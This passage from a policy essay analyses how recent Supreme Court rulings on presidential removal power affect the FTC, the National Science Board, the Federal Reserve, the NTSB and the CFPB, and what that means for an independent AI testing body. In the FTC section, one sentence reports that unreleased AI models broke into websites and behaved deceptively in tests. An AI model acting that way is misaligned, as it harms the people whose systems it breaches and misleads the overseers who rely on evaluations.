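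An evaluation body that tests models by agreement and publishes the results fits that description far better than the FTC does. But the exception might not protect a body like CAISI, which is part of a department and works for a secretary. Roberts was describing agencies that assist Congress, and he added that Congress may not "foist" them on the President. The exception might also not apply if a law let the testers demand access to a model or made its release depend on their verdict, because a court could reasonably conclude that they were carrying out the law against a private company.

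The Court did not say whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from removal. CAISI's director is probably an inferior officer, if an officer at all, because the commerce secretary chooses the director, who works under the head of NIST. According to the Congressional Research Service, two older rulings let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers, but the reasoning in *Slaughter* may undermine them. The Court had also described this exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A director who runs an office and signs agreements with companies might not qualify. Obernolte's bill could add a for-cause clause for CAISI's director, but the clause might not survive a lawsuit.

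Roberts set aside two other groups: the judges of courts such as the Tax Court, which Congress created outside the regular judiciary, and the Federal Reserve, whose history goes back to the early national banks. On the same day, the Court kept Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office in *Trump v. Cook* (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

### Gorsuch's warning and Sotomayor's dissent

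Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the powers that Presidents will now inherit. Congress had let independent agencies write rules, some backed by criminal penalties, and judge disputes, perhaps only because it thought the President would not control them. Gorsuch wrote that the agencies can still judge disputes in-house, but they now answer to the President. The risk is greatest when one person directs several agencies at once. A company that has fallen out of favor might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, then face a hostile FTC rule and a prosecution for an offense that the securities regulator has just defined.

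Gorsuch doubted that Congress could fix this, because it gave the powers away by simple majority and a President can veto any attempt to take them back. The remedy in the concurrence is for courts to stop agencies from making law without clear instructions from Congress, and to return private disputes to judges and juries. Gorsuch also had little fondness for the old design. Humphrey apparently owed the FTC post to party loyalty and had close ties to lumber interests that an FTC investigation had embarrassed, so for-cause removal, in its most famous case, may have protected an official who was already partly captured.

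Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought *Humphrey's* should have settled the case, since it upheld the same clause in the same statute. The dissent also rejects the majority's history. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* that the Senate's consent would be needed to displace officials as well as to appoint them. *Myers* concerned a law that gave the Senate a veto over removals, not one that listed the permitted reasons for removal. And Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had built agencies on the FTC's model for well over a century, with hardly any presidential objection.

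Sotomayor accepted that accountability to the President matters, but argued that the Constitution also values continuity and impartial administration, and that Congress is better placed than judges to balance them. Presidents already had a great deal of influence over the FTC because they named its chair, shaped its budget, and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. In her view, if the modern FTC had gained too much power, the Court could have taken away the excess and kept the commissioners' protection from removal. She also accused the majority of leaving courts to guess what happens to inferior officers and the civil service.

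Sotomayor is persuasive that the FTC could be kept answerable without at-will removal, because its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. The same shifts suggest that the FTC was less independent than defenders of the old arrangement tend to claim. Gorsuch's remedy has a practical drawback for AI. A Congress that wanted to keep power from the President would have to write detailed rules for AI models into the statute, and would have trouble keeping them current when companies release new models every few months.

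### The commission without its minority

For-cause removal lasted at the FTC from 1914 until 2025, and no President challenged it there between 1935 and 2025, partly out of habit. Gorsuch points out that the law creating the Securities and Exchange Commission contains no removal protection, yet in practice its members were generally as independent as those of other commissions. Presidents evidently thought that dismissing commissioners was not worth the consequences, and the text of the statute made less difference than lawyers assumed.

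In 2025, for-cause protection did not stop President Trump from dismissing two Democratic commissioners, even though Republicans were already on course for a majority. The commission had three Democrats and two Republicans when he took office in January. On the first day, he made Andrew Ferguson, one of the Republicans, the chair. Lina Khan, the outgoing chair, resigned a few weeks later, leaving two members from each party, and Trump nominated a replacement whose confirmation would have given Republicans a three-to-two majority. In March, before the Senate had acted, Trump dismissed both remaining Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The dismissal letter said that their service did not fit the administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance.

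Trump could have taken control of the FTC within the rules by waiting for the Senate to confirm a nominee. The dismissals gave him control sooner and removed the commissioners who could object from inside. Bedoya resigned while the case was pending, and the court dropped his half of the lawsuit. The commission had only two members when the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026. The law still limited how many commissioners could come from one party, but as Sotomayor observed, a President can get around that limit by dismissing everyone from the other party.

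In February 2025, Trump went beyond dismissing commissioners and signed Executive Order 14215, which extended White House review of significant new rules to many independent agencies. Earlier Presidents had required this review for ordinary departments but had mostly exempted the independent commissions. The order also bars federal employees from adopting a legal position that contradicts the President or the attorney general. Under these rules, a commission could lose much of its freedom to decide policy even if it kept all five members.

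Congress could try to rebuild some of the protection through procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members who must be present, or a supermajority rule. If the FTC needed four of its five votes to act, every decision would need a member from outside the President's party, because no party can hold more than three seats. If the President dismissed both minority members, the remaining three could not act.

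A quorum requirement would discourage a President who wants to use the agency against someone from firing its members, but it would help a President who wants the agency to stop working. For an AI testing body, a President who wants it to stop working is the more likely danger. If a quorum had to approve every report, a White House that disliked the reports could stop them by removing two or three members.

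### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has remained active on AI since losing its minority-party commissioners. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, it opened an investigation of the two companies in the summer of 2026. The investigation became public at the end of September. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the companies were facing scrutiny over security incidents they had not previously disclosed.

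On 14 October the commission sent both companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, for records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC relied on its general power over unfair or deceptive conduct, so it needs no AI statute to investigate whether a company misled customers about safety. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on a day when the company was pitching its stock offering to investors, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

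The FTC had good reasons to investigate. Unreleased models had broken into websites and had behaved deceptively in tests, and a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over chatbot safety on the same day the subpoenas went out. The FTC also pursued both companies, not just Anthropic, which was in open conflict with the administration. A commission with two Democrats might well have approved the same demands.

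But on 4 October, the President also named Ferguson, the FTC chairman, as one of the heads of the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group soon responded to Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems by ordering all AI companies to report and fix such incidents. Days later, the FTC sent Anthropic a subpoena. Curi describes the investigation as one of several firm measures the administration has taken with AI companies.

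No published evidence shows that the White House ordered the investigation or chose its targets, but outsiders have less evidence for judging the case than they would have had before 2025. When a Democratic commissioner voted with a Republican chair to investigate a company, the vote was some evidence that the case had merit. People who suspect retaliation will have no such vote to reassure them if the FTC eventually fines Anthropic, and others will suspect a deal if it drops the case.

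### The National Science Board

On 24 April 2026, two months before the *Slaughter* ruling, the President removed the entire National Science Board. The board helps set policy for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, and advises Congress and the President. Twenty-two of its 24 appointed seats were filled. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports that every member received an email ending their appointment immediately, with no explanation.

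The members had six-year terms, which Congress staggered so that the whole board would not turn over at once. Marvi Matos Rodriguez, one of the dismissed members, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the long terms were meant to let members do work that outlasts a single administration. But the law set no grounds for removal, so members could be dismissed before their terms ended and had much weaker protection than the FTC's commissioners. *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (The California Tech, 2026) explains that they had also lost a political safeguard when a 2012 law ended Senate confirmation for the board.

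A week after the dismissals, the White House cited *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) as its legal reason, according to *Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026). The ruling limits the decisions that officials without Senate confirmation can make on their own, but the Court left the officials in that case in their jobs and gave a Senate-confirmed superior the power to review their decisions. Julia Phillips, a dismissed member, said the board had already adapted by presenting its positions as recommendations. H. Jefferson Powell, a constitutional scholar at Duke University, told The California Tech that there was "a puzzling disconnect" between the reason and the remedy, because new members appointed in the same way would have the same problem.

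The White House said it wanted to work with Congress to update the law. Four days after the dismissals, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, the board's website showed a banner reading "Pending New Appointments" in place of its list of members. On 12 May, Representative Zoe Lofgren and 31 other House members demanded the board's reinstatement in a non-binding letter.

An AI evaluation body would probably resemble the National Science Board more than the FTC, with part-time experts who advise and publish but do not impose penalties. Courts are more likely to uphold a for-cause removal clause for that kind of board, provided the board does not also set policy for an agency. Congress had never given the Science Board such a clause, so its members could not make even the argument that Slaughter took to the Supreme Court.

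## The Federal Reserve: the protection that survived

The governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, have a protection that the National Science Board's members lacked, a clause that limits the reasons a President may dismiss them. *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection at the FTC and, by ABA Journal's count, threatened it at roughly two dozen other agencies. On the same day, five justices kept it for the Federal Reserve.

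### Several protections at once

The Federal Reserve's Board has seven governors, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for staggered fourteen-year terms. One seat comes open every two years, so a President who relied on expiring terms would need seven or eight years to choose a majority, compared with about four at the FTC. In practice many governors leave early, which shortens the wait. The President may remove a governor only "for cause", and the law does not list the causes. Congress accidentally deleted the "for cause" requirement in 1933 and restored it in 1935.

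The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget. It earns interest on the government bonds it holds, pays its costs and sends what is left to the Treasury, so a hostile committee in Congress has no annual grant to cut.

The governors share decisions on interest rates with five of the twelve presidents of the regional reserve banks, which commercial banks own. Congress has told the system to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Those goals are narrow compared with the FTC's 80 statutes, and anyone can check progress in the monthly figures for prices and jobs. But the Board also regulates banks, and that power was the main difficulty when the justices had to explain why the Federal Reserve is different.

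### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Lisa Cook, an economist whom President Biden appointed to the Board in 2022, has a term that runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who directs the federal agency that oversees housing finance, posted a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. In 2021, before joining the Board, she had taken out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan and, 14 days later, a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia. Pulte alleged that she had claimed both as her principal residence, which can earn a borrower a lower rate. Cook denies committing fraud.

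Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, President Trump, who was pressing the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, wrote online that Cook "must resign, now!!!" Five days after the post, he sent a letter removing her from office immediately. No President had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111 years. Pulte was in a weak position to be a neutral accuser, because under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling the President could remove him at will.

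Cook sued, and a district judge ordered the Board to let her keep working. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. Cook therefore kept her seat through ten months of litigation, while Slaughter, who had also won in the trial court, spent most of that time out of office.

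### Notice, and a chance to answer

The majority decided the case on the narrow ground that Trump had skipped a required procedure. In 1901 and 1903 the Court had written that notice and a hearing are "essential" before an officer with a fixed term is removed. The Federal Reserve Act, passed ten years later, mentions neither, but the majority concluded that Congress had written it with this rule in mind.

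The hearing can be an exchange of documents, since a governor has no right to a trial or even a meeting with the President. But she must get some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond, and a deadline for doing so. The government argued that Trump's social media post had already given Cook notice. Roberts pointed out that the post did not clearly state the charge or invite an answer.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress explicitly requires a hearing when it wants one. Congress created the National Labor Relations Board a month before it restored the Federal Reserve's clause in 1935, and the President could remove the board's members only "upon notice and hearing". Thomas also noted that the officers in both of the older cases had lost. The majority replied that they lost because neither had a fixed term protected from at-will dismissal. Thomas has a point about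 the wording, and anyone drafting a law for another body would be unwise to leave judges to infer the procedure.

### What counts as a cause

The government argued that "cause" covers any concern the President has about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, but not a disagreement over policy. Cook argued that it covers only poor performance in office, such as neglect of duty, or ineligibility for the post. The majority rejected both readings and set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work.

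The central question, in words Roberts took from an 1879 New York case, is whether the stated cause implies that the official is unfit for the job or whether the President simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. Roberts reasoned that if any past mistake were sufficient cause, a President could always find a pretext. Every governor would know this, and it would weigh on their votes.

Under this test, a court must judge a President's motive, which is hard to prove. The opinion calls for courts to defer to the President without being naive, but it does not list the evidence that would expose a pretext. Timing is one obvious kind of evidence, and so is the treatment of other officials who did the same thing. A fraud conviction would probably justify removing an official who supervises banks, but an unproven accusation that emerges during a dispute over interest rates is a much weaker reason.

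The majority did not accept Cook's claim that private conduct before taking office can never justify removal. Opponents may therefore search an official's whole past for a reason to remove them. The head of an AI testing body would be an easy target, because they may well have worked for an AI company or owned shares in one.

The majority also held that a judge may keep a governor in office while the lawsuit continues if the governor is likely to win. The government wanted judges to wait and perhaps award back pay afterward, which was all that Humphrey's estate got. Thomas wrote that the Court had never before upheld an order blocking a President's removal of an executive officer. For an official with a term of four or five years, such an order may matter more than the final judgment, because the term could end before the case does.

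### The second attempt

The ruling was interim. Kavanaugh stressed in a concurrence that it did not decide whether Trump may remove Cook, since no court had yet established the facts. The record did not even include the mortgage documents. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, complained that the Supreme Court had frozen the case in the lower courts for nine months. The majority confirmed in a footnote that the President may try again to remove her.

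On 20 July, both sides in the dispute over Trump's attempt to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook asked the appeals court to send the case back (Raw Story, *Trump abandons appeal after Supreme Court smackdown*, 2026). In early August the White House told Cook that Trump was considering firing her (CBS News, *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*) and demanded a response (ABC News, *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook*, 2026). The allegations against her were still untested (Horsley, *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). Late that month Cook answered that the administration had no legal basis to remove her (ABC News, *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her*, 2026).

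This time the White House gave Cook notice and asked for a reply, as the Court had required. Any determined government can satisfy a procedural rule. If Trump dismisses Cook again, a judge will have to apply the "more congenial" test. Until that happens, no one will know how strong the protection is. So far it has given her more time in office, but she has faced a long lawsuit and her job is still under threat.

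### Does central bank independence change anything?

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurrence quotes a brief by former Treasury secretaries to show that economic experts "of all stripes" think the Federal Reserve's independence is critical to the economy. Economists have been testing that belief since the 1980s, with more mixed results than the quotation suggests.

Researchers usually measure a central bank's independence by scoring its founding law. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti did this for 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They coded 16 legal features, such as the length of the governor's term, who can dismiss the governor, who wins a dispute over policy, and how easily the government can borrow from the bank.

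The best-known study of central bank independence, published by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers in 1993, compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Inflation averaged about 3 percent a year in Germany and Switzerland, the highest scorers for independence, and about 8 percent in Spain and New Zealand, the lowest. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to harm either. But this was a simple correlation across 16 countries, which does not show that independence caused the lower inflation.

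Cukierman and colleagues found a similar link in industrial countries but none in developing ones, where governments often ignored the law. For developing countries, they counted how often the central bank governor changed, and found that frequent turnover went with high inflation. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year. They suggested that a bank is probably dependent once its governor changes more than about once every four or five years, because governors then tend to leave office before the politicians they are supposed to resist. CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026, counting Raman as acting head, which is a higher rate of turnover than Argentina's average, though in a single year.

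All of these correlations may not mean that independence lowers inflation. A country whose voters hate inflation may elect careful governments and also pass a law protecting its central bank, in which case the law isn't what keeps inflation low. High inflation can also get central bank governors fired, so turnover may be a result of inflation as well as a cause. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other financial firms keep inflation low by lobbying against it and defending the central bank. Once he included a measure of their influence, legal independence explained nothing further. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) studied 62 countries from 1973 to 1994 and found that independence mattered little after they accounted for other differences, such as openness to trade.

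Later work supports part of the original claim. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found that journals had favored results showing an effect, but that some effect remained after they corrected for this bias. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) argued that results differ so much between countries because a law making the central bank independent has the most effect where politicians face moderate constraints. They reasoned that politicians get around the law where constraints are weak, while policy was already sound where constraints are strong.

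Recent research measures political pressure directly, which is more informative about a body whose legal protection stays the same while politicians pressure it. Carola Binder (2021) searched country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found that in a typical year about a tenth of the banks faced reported pressure, nearly always to loosen policy.

Thomas Drechsel (2024) used presidential archives to count personal contacts between Presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160, and Bill Clinton had six. Because a meeting can be innocent or a response to a crisis, Drechsel used Nixon's well-documented campaign for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election to identify political pressure in the data. Drechsel estimated that half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, raises prices by more than 8 percent in the long run and brings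 no lasting gain in output. The estimate depends heavily on one President. Nixon applied this pressure without dismissing the chairman, Arthur Burns, and while every legal protection was in place.

Francesco Bianchi and colleagues (2023) addressed reverse causation by comparing market prices just before and after tweets in which Trump criticized the Federal Reserve during his first term. Traders lowered their forecasts of interest rates within minutes, too quickly for inflation to have changed. They evidently thought that criticism alone might influence the bank, even though its governors had secure jobs.

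A clause restricting removal probably helps, though nobody has established by how much, and it does not stop an official from giving in to political pressure. None of this research covers testing bodies, whose work has no obvious counterpart to inflation.

### Why the Court made an exception, and whether AI could have one

The Federal Reserve plainly exercises executive power in the sense of *Slaughter*. Thomas's dissent in *Cook* lists its powers to impose fines of up to $1 million a day and ban individuals from banking. Roberts answered mainly with history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, and its directors answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted this because he thought mere "suspicion" of political control would ruin the bank's credit. The President appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Roberts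 concluded that the Federal Reserve follows in this tradition, even though it is more powerful than either bank.

AI has no such tradition. The closest thing to one is the record of NIST, which houses CAISI, and that record includes a political removal. In 1953, when NIST was the National Bureau of Standards, its tests showed that a commercial battery additive did not work. The commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, sided with the manufacturer and forced the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. No law protected the post, and Astin got it back because scientists protested.

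Roberts's history also shows the danger of a charter that expires. President Andrew Jackson, who loathed the Second Bank, did not need to remove its directors to end it. He vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and won reelection. The Federal Reserve also began with a twenty-year charter, but Congress made it permanent in 1927, whereas Obernolte's bill would give CAISI five years.

An argument based on the Federal Reserve's function would suit AI better. Roberts wrote that the Fed needs to be independent and to appear so, because politicians often prefer short-term gains to long-term growth. The same is true of a body that tests AI models. But the Court cannot rely on function without undoing *Slaughter*, where it refused to ask whether a limit on removal was reasonable. AI oversight also differs from central banking. The public can see from monthly inflation figures when a central bank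 is failing, but no comparable figure exists for AI safety. An interest rate applies to the whole economy, whereas an AI regulator would rule on individual companies, which would have a strong reason to capture it.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* and asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception. She also noted that the majority did not say whether other bodies might qualify. Justice Elena Kagan had raised a similar problem a year earlier, in 2025. Reason's *Trump Can Fire a Lot of People* recounts how the Court, while letting Trump dismiss a labor board member, described the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Kagan answered that its independence rested on the same foundations as that of the other agencies.

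The charge that the Fed's exception is arbitrary is largely fair. Kavanaugh came close to conceding that the motive was practical when he wrote that he would not risk destabilizing the economy while the justices considered the question further. An AI agency could not point to a similar risk, at least until markets depend on its reports as they do on the Fed's decisions.

The close vote does not make the exception fragile. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted by News From The States, called the ruling "cold comfort" because it was so close, but the justices were closely divided over Cook's case, not over the Federal Reserve's protection. Only Thomas would have struck that protection down. Alito, Barrett and Justice Neil Gorsuch declined to decide whether it is constitutional, and the government had not challenged it.

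Congress might try to extend this protection to AI regulation by giving the Federal Reserve authority over AI. In a footnote, the majority approved the bank's existing powers but declined to suggest that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". It did not forbid such additions, and Jones Day (2026) lists the extent of the bank's protected executive power as an open question. But licensing AI models would be far from monetary policy. The Federal Reserve could more plausibly examine how the banks it already supervises use AI.

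An AI regulator should not expect the Federal Reserve's protection. An evaluation body has a better chance of being protected on the ground that it holds no executive power. If Congress gave such a body a removal clause, *Cook* would only partly protect its director, because Roberts tied the high threshold for "cause" to the Federal Reserve's unique history. Judges might accept a weaker reason for dismissing the director. A careful statute would therefore list the permitted causes, require written charges and time to answer them, and let the director stay in office during a lawsuit. It would also have to say that courts can review the dismissal, because judges in some older cases took a detailed removal procedure to mean that the legislature wanted no other check.

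## The National Transportation Safety Board: investigation without enforcement powers

A federal judge has already had to decide whether the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which mainly writes reports, holds executive power. The NTSB investigates plane crashes, derailments and other transport accidents, but it cannot write safety rules or ground airlines. Congress nevertheless gave its members the same protection from dismissal as the FTC's commissioners. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed an NTSB member without giving a reason.

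### From wreckage to recommendation

The board began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, so it had to investigate accidents for which the department's Federal Aviation Administration might be partly to blame. Congress moved it out of the department in 1974, declaring that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. Its current statute, reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*, makes it "an independent establishment" of the government.

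The President nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms. No more than three may come from one party, and at least three must have technical expertise. Because one term ends each year, every President can appoint at least four members, as the dismissed member's lawyers pointed out in Democracy Forward's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2025). A President can therefore reshape the board within one term without removing anyone, which weakens the complaint that voters have no say over it.

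After a crash, the board's investigators can enter the property where the wreckage lies, inspect the operator's records, and subpoena witnesses and documents. The board also invites the airline and the manufacturer to join the investigation as "parties", because their engineers know the aircraft best. It keeps their lawyers and insurers out, and its own staff write the analysis. Researchers at RAND warned in 2000 that the parties' fear of lawsuits could still distort what they contributed. An AI tester would have the same difficulty, since the people who best understand a new model work for the company that built it.

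The law requires the board to publish a report on every accident it investigates. The members vote on the probable cause of major accidents at an open meeting, while staff can approve many of the reports on smaller ones. Nobody may use a report as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over its wording.

The board's recommendations are not binding, but the transportation secretary must answer them. Within 90 days, the secretary must say in a public written response whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. In March 2025, six weeks after a collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner killed 67 people near Washington, the board urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever planes were using certain runways. The FAA did so within days.

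When the board sends a budget request to the White House budget office, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. The same rule covers its testimony and legislative proposals, and no other agency may insist on reviewing them first. Congress can therefore see how much the board wanted before any White House cuts. But the board still needs an annual appropriation. When government funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, the board furloughed many employees, including all its administrative law judges, according to the NTSB's *Notice of Unavailability* (2025).

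### The dismissal of Alvin Brown

Alvin Brown, the board's vice chair, was a Democrat appointed by President Biden. On 5 May 2025 the White House personnel office emailed him one sentence ending his appointment immediately, more than 18 months before his term was due to end. He had to return his government equipment and ID within a day.

Brown sued a month later. The email did not meet the statute's cause requirement, but the government argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. Newsday reported that the White House said the removal was based on performance. Judge Dabney Friedrich paused the main claim in December 2025 to wait for the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

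Without waiting for a ruling on Brown's first suit, the President nominated John DeLeeuw for Brown's seat in January 2026, and DeLeeuw took the oath on 16 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*. Brown then filed a second suit to remove DeLeeuw. Friedrich dismissed both suits on 31 October. According to the Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, the judge held that under *Slaughter* the board's members exercised executive power, so Congress could not shield them from removal by the President.

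Brown, the board's only Black member, had also argued that the dismissal was racially discriminatory. The government denied this and argued that courts cannot second-guess such firings for any reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability* (2026). Friedrich rejected the discrimination claim because the firing was neutral on its face, but left Brown free to bring it again.

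The court's docket showed no appeal as of 16 November. Brown has until 30 December to file one, because parties have 60 days to appeal in suits against the federal government. The term Brown sued to finish ends on 31 December.

In early March 2026 the White House dismissed a second member, the Republican Todd Inman, and this time gave reasons, including that he had missed at least half of the board's meetings. Inman "categorically" denied the allegations and called the firing "a political hit job", according to Fortune (2026). If true, the absences would probably count as neglect of duty, and under the old law a judge could have checked the attendance records.

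Inman's removal left the board with three members, the minimum needed to vote, and more than 1,000 open investigations. One more dismissal or resignation would have stopped it from voting on anything. DeLeeuw's arrival a few days later brought the board to two Republicans and two Democrats, with one seat for the President to fill, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. The NTSB therefore kept members from both parties, unlike the FTC.

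### Which of the board's powers are executive

Brown's case seemed promising because the board mainly finds the causes of accidents and makes recommendations. In 1999 Chief Judge Harry Edwards of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that the board "does not function as a traditional regulatory or adjudicatory body". But it also has powers over private people and companies. Those powers make his case difficult under *Slaughter*, which treated an agency as executive whenever it carries out a law against private parties.

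The power to sue is the clearest problem. By statute, the board can sue a person in federal court to enforce its orders on handling aircraft wreckage, among other rules, and violators can face civil penalties. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court counted the FTC's power to sue as executive.

The FAA makes and enforces the rules for pilots, but a pilot whose license it suspends or revokes can appeal to the board. Brown's lawyers could argue that the board acts here like a court, checking a decision made by another agency. In 1958 the Supreme Court protected a member of a commission that judged war claims for roughly that reason. But the Court in *Slaughter* treated the FTC's in-house cases as executive, and a ruling that ends a pilot's career applies the law to a private person at least as directly.

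Whether the safety board executes the law when it issues a subpoena is a closer question. Congressional committees also subpoena witnesses, and they are not generally considered to be executing the law when they do. Brown's brief cites *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), in which the Supreme Court treated the subpoena as an ordinary part of legislating. The safety board, however, can itself sue a recipient who refuses to comply.

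Reporting is the least executive part of the board's work. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), the father of a pilot killed in a crash challenged the board's finding on the cause. The D.C. Circuit refused to review the finding because an accident report has no legal consequences. Friedrich's ruling concerned officials who held all of these powers, so it does not settle whether members of a body that only reported could be protected from removal.

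### An AI tester without those powers

Congress could create an AI evaluation body with none of the NTSB's coercive powers. It would test models that companies shared voluntarily, decide no appeals, and publish non-binding results. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear any appeal by Brown, has hinted that such a body could keep for-cause protection. In *Harris v. Bessent*, decided on 5 December 2025, it upheld the President's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris from the board that hears civil servants' appeals. The majority suggested that protection might survive for "only agencies with purely advisory functions", as quoted in the National Law Review, and gave the US Commission on Civil Rights as an example.

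The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, the D.C. Circuit's example of a "purely advisory" body, has more power than that phrase suggests. The commission studies discrimination and reports to the President and Congress, and the President may remove its members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Yet it can issue subpoenas, which the attorney general enforces in court. The Supreme Court described its work in *Hannah v. Larche* (1960) as "purely investigative and fact-finding". If the D.C. Circuit meant its example seriously, Congress could perhaps let an AI tester with the same protection from removal demand access to a model, as long as an official whom the President can dismiss decides whether to take an uncooperative company to court.

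There are good reasons not to rely on this remark, which was an aside about a kind of agency that was not before the court and came six months before *Slaughter*. *SCOTUS rejects Trump-fired board member claiming judge-like 'protections' for 'unpopular' moves* (Naham, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined in October 2026 to hear Wilcox's appeal, which claimed protections like a judge's. The denial left the D.C. Circuit's judgment in place without endorsing its reasoning.

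An AI tester would also do more than write reports. CAISI signs agreements with companies on the government's behalf, keeps their secrets and shares findings with security agencies. An American tester would probably also deal with foreign institutes, which a government lawyer could call conducting foreign relations. Its results might become part of an enforcement decision, for example if the Commerce Department required an export license whenever the tester found a dangerous capability. Congress could forbid agencies to rely on the tester's results alone, much as it keeps accident reports out of damages suits, but this would make the results less useful to the people who most need them.

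A President could also object that Congress should not be able to stop the President from replacing the advisers on a purely advisory body. Chief Justice Roberts's warning in *Slaughter* against foisting independent agencies on the President lends some support to this objection. The objection would be weaker if the body's reports went to Congress and helped legislators write laws.

An AI tester with no coercive powers has a reasonable claim to for-cause protection, and a stronger one than the safety board had. But it would have the same weak access to models that today's institutes have, whereas the board's investigators can examine wreckage without an airline's consent. Congress could give a separate regulator the power to demand access and leave the tester to measure whatever the regulator obtained. The tester would then need no coercive powers, but the regulator would answer to the President,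 who could influence which models the tester saw.

### What still protects the board

Brown's defeat removed only one of the board's protections, the limit on the President's power to dismiss members. The board is still outside the Department of Transportation, the law still requires it to investigate and publish, and the secretary must still answer its recommendations.

These protections have had some effect in practice. In January 2026, eight months after Brown's dismissal, the four remaining members held a public meeting on the collision near Washington and blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path. The board published this unwelcome finding about a federal agency while the government was arguing in court that the President could dismiss any board member. The board was still handling pilots' appeals in July, when its law judges issued the *General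 Standing Order Applicable to All Cases Before Tribunal* (2026). The January meeting is reassuring evidence, but it came before Inman's removal and before *Slaughter*.

The board also benefits from the fact that plane crashes are public. Families, reporters and foreign manufacturers expect a report and would notice if it never came. A dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model may be known only to the company and the testers, so the public would not know that a report was missing. A law could partly make up for this by requiring the tester to announce each evaluation when it begins, with a date by which it must publish a result or explain the delay.

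The budget rule may be more vulnerable than it looks. In 1982 the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not require the FAA's head to send it budget requests and testimony without review by the rest of the executive branch. The safety board could once argue that it was different because the FAA is an ordinary agency within a department, but that argument is harder to make after Friedrich's ruling. Even if the rule survives, a member who can be dismissed at any time may hesitate to tell Congress that the President's budget is too small.

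## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: funding outside the annual budget

Unlike the NTSB, which needs an appropriation from Congress every year, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) draws its money from the Federal Reserve. Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the subprime mortgage market collapsed, to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. In 2025 the official running the bureau wanted to close it and stopped asking the Federal Reserve for money.

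### One director with a guaranteed income

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a multi-member commission in 2007. Congress instead chose a single director, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms to a five-year term. As at the FTC, the President could dismiss the director only for cause.

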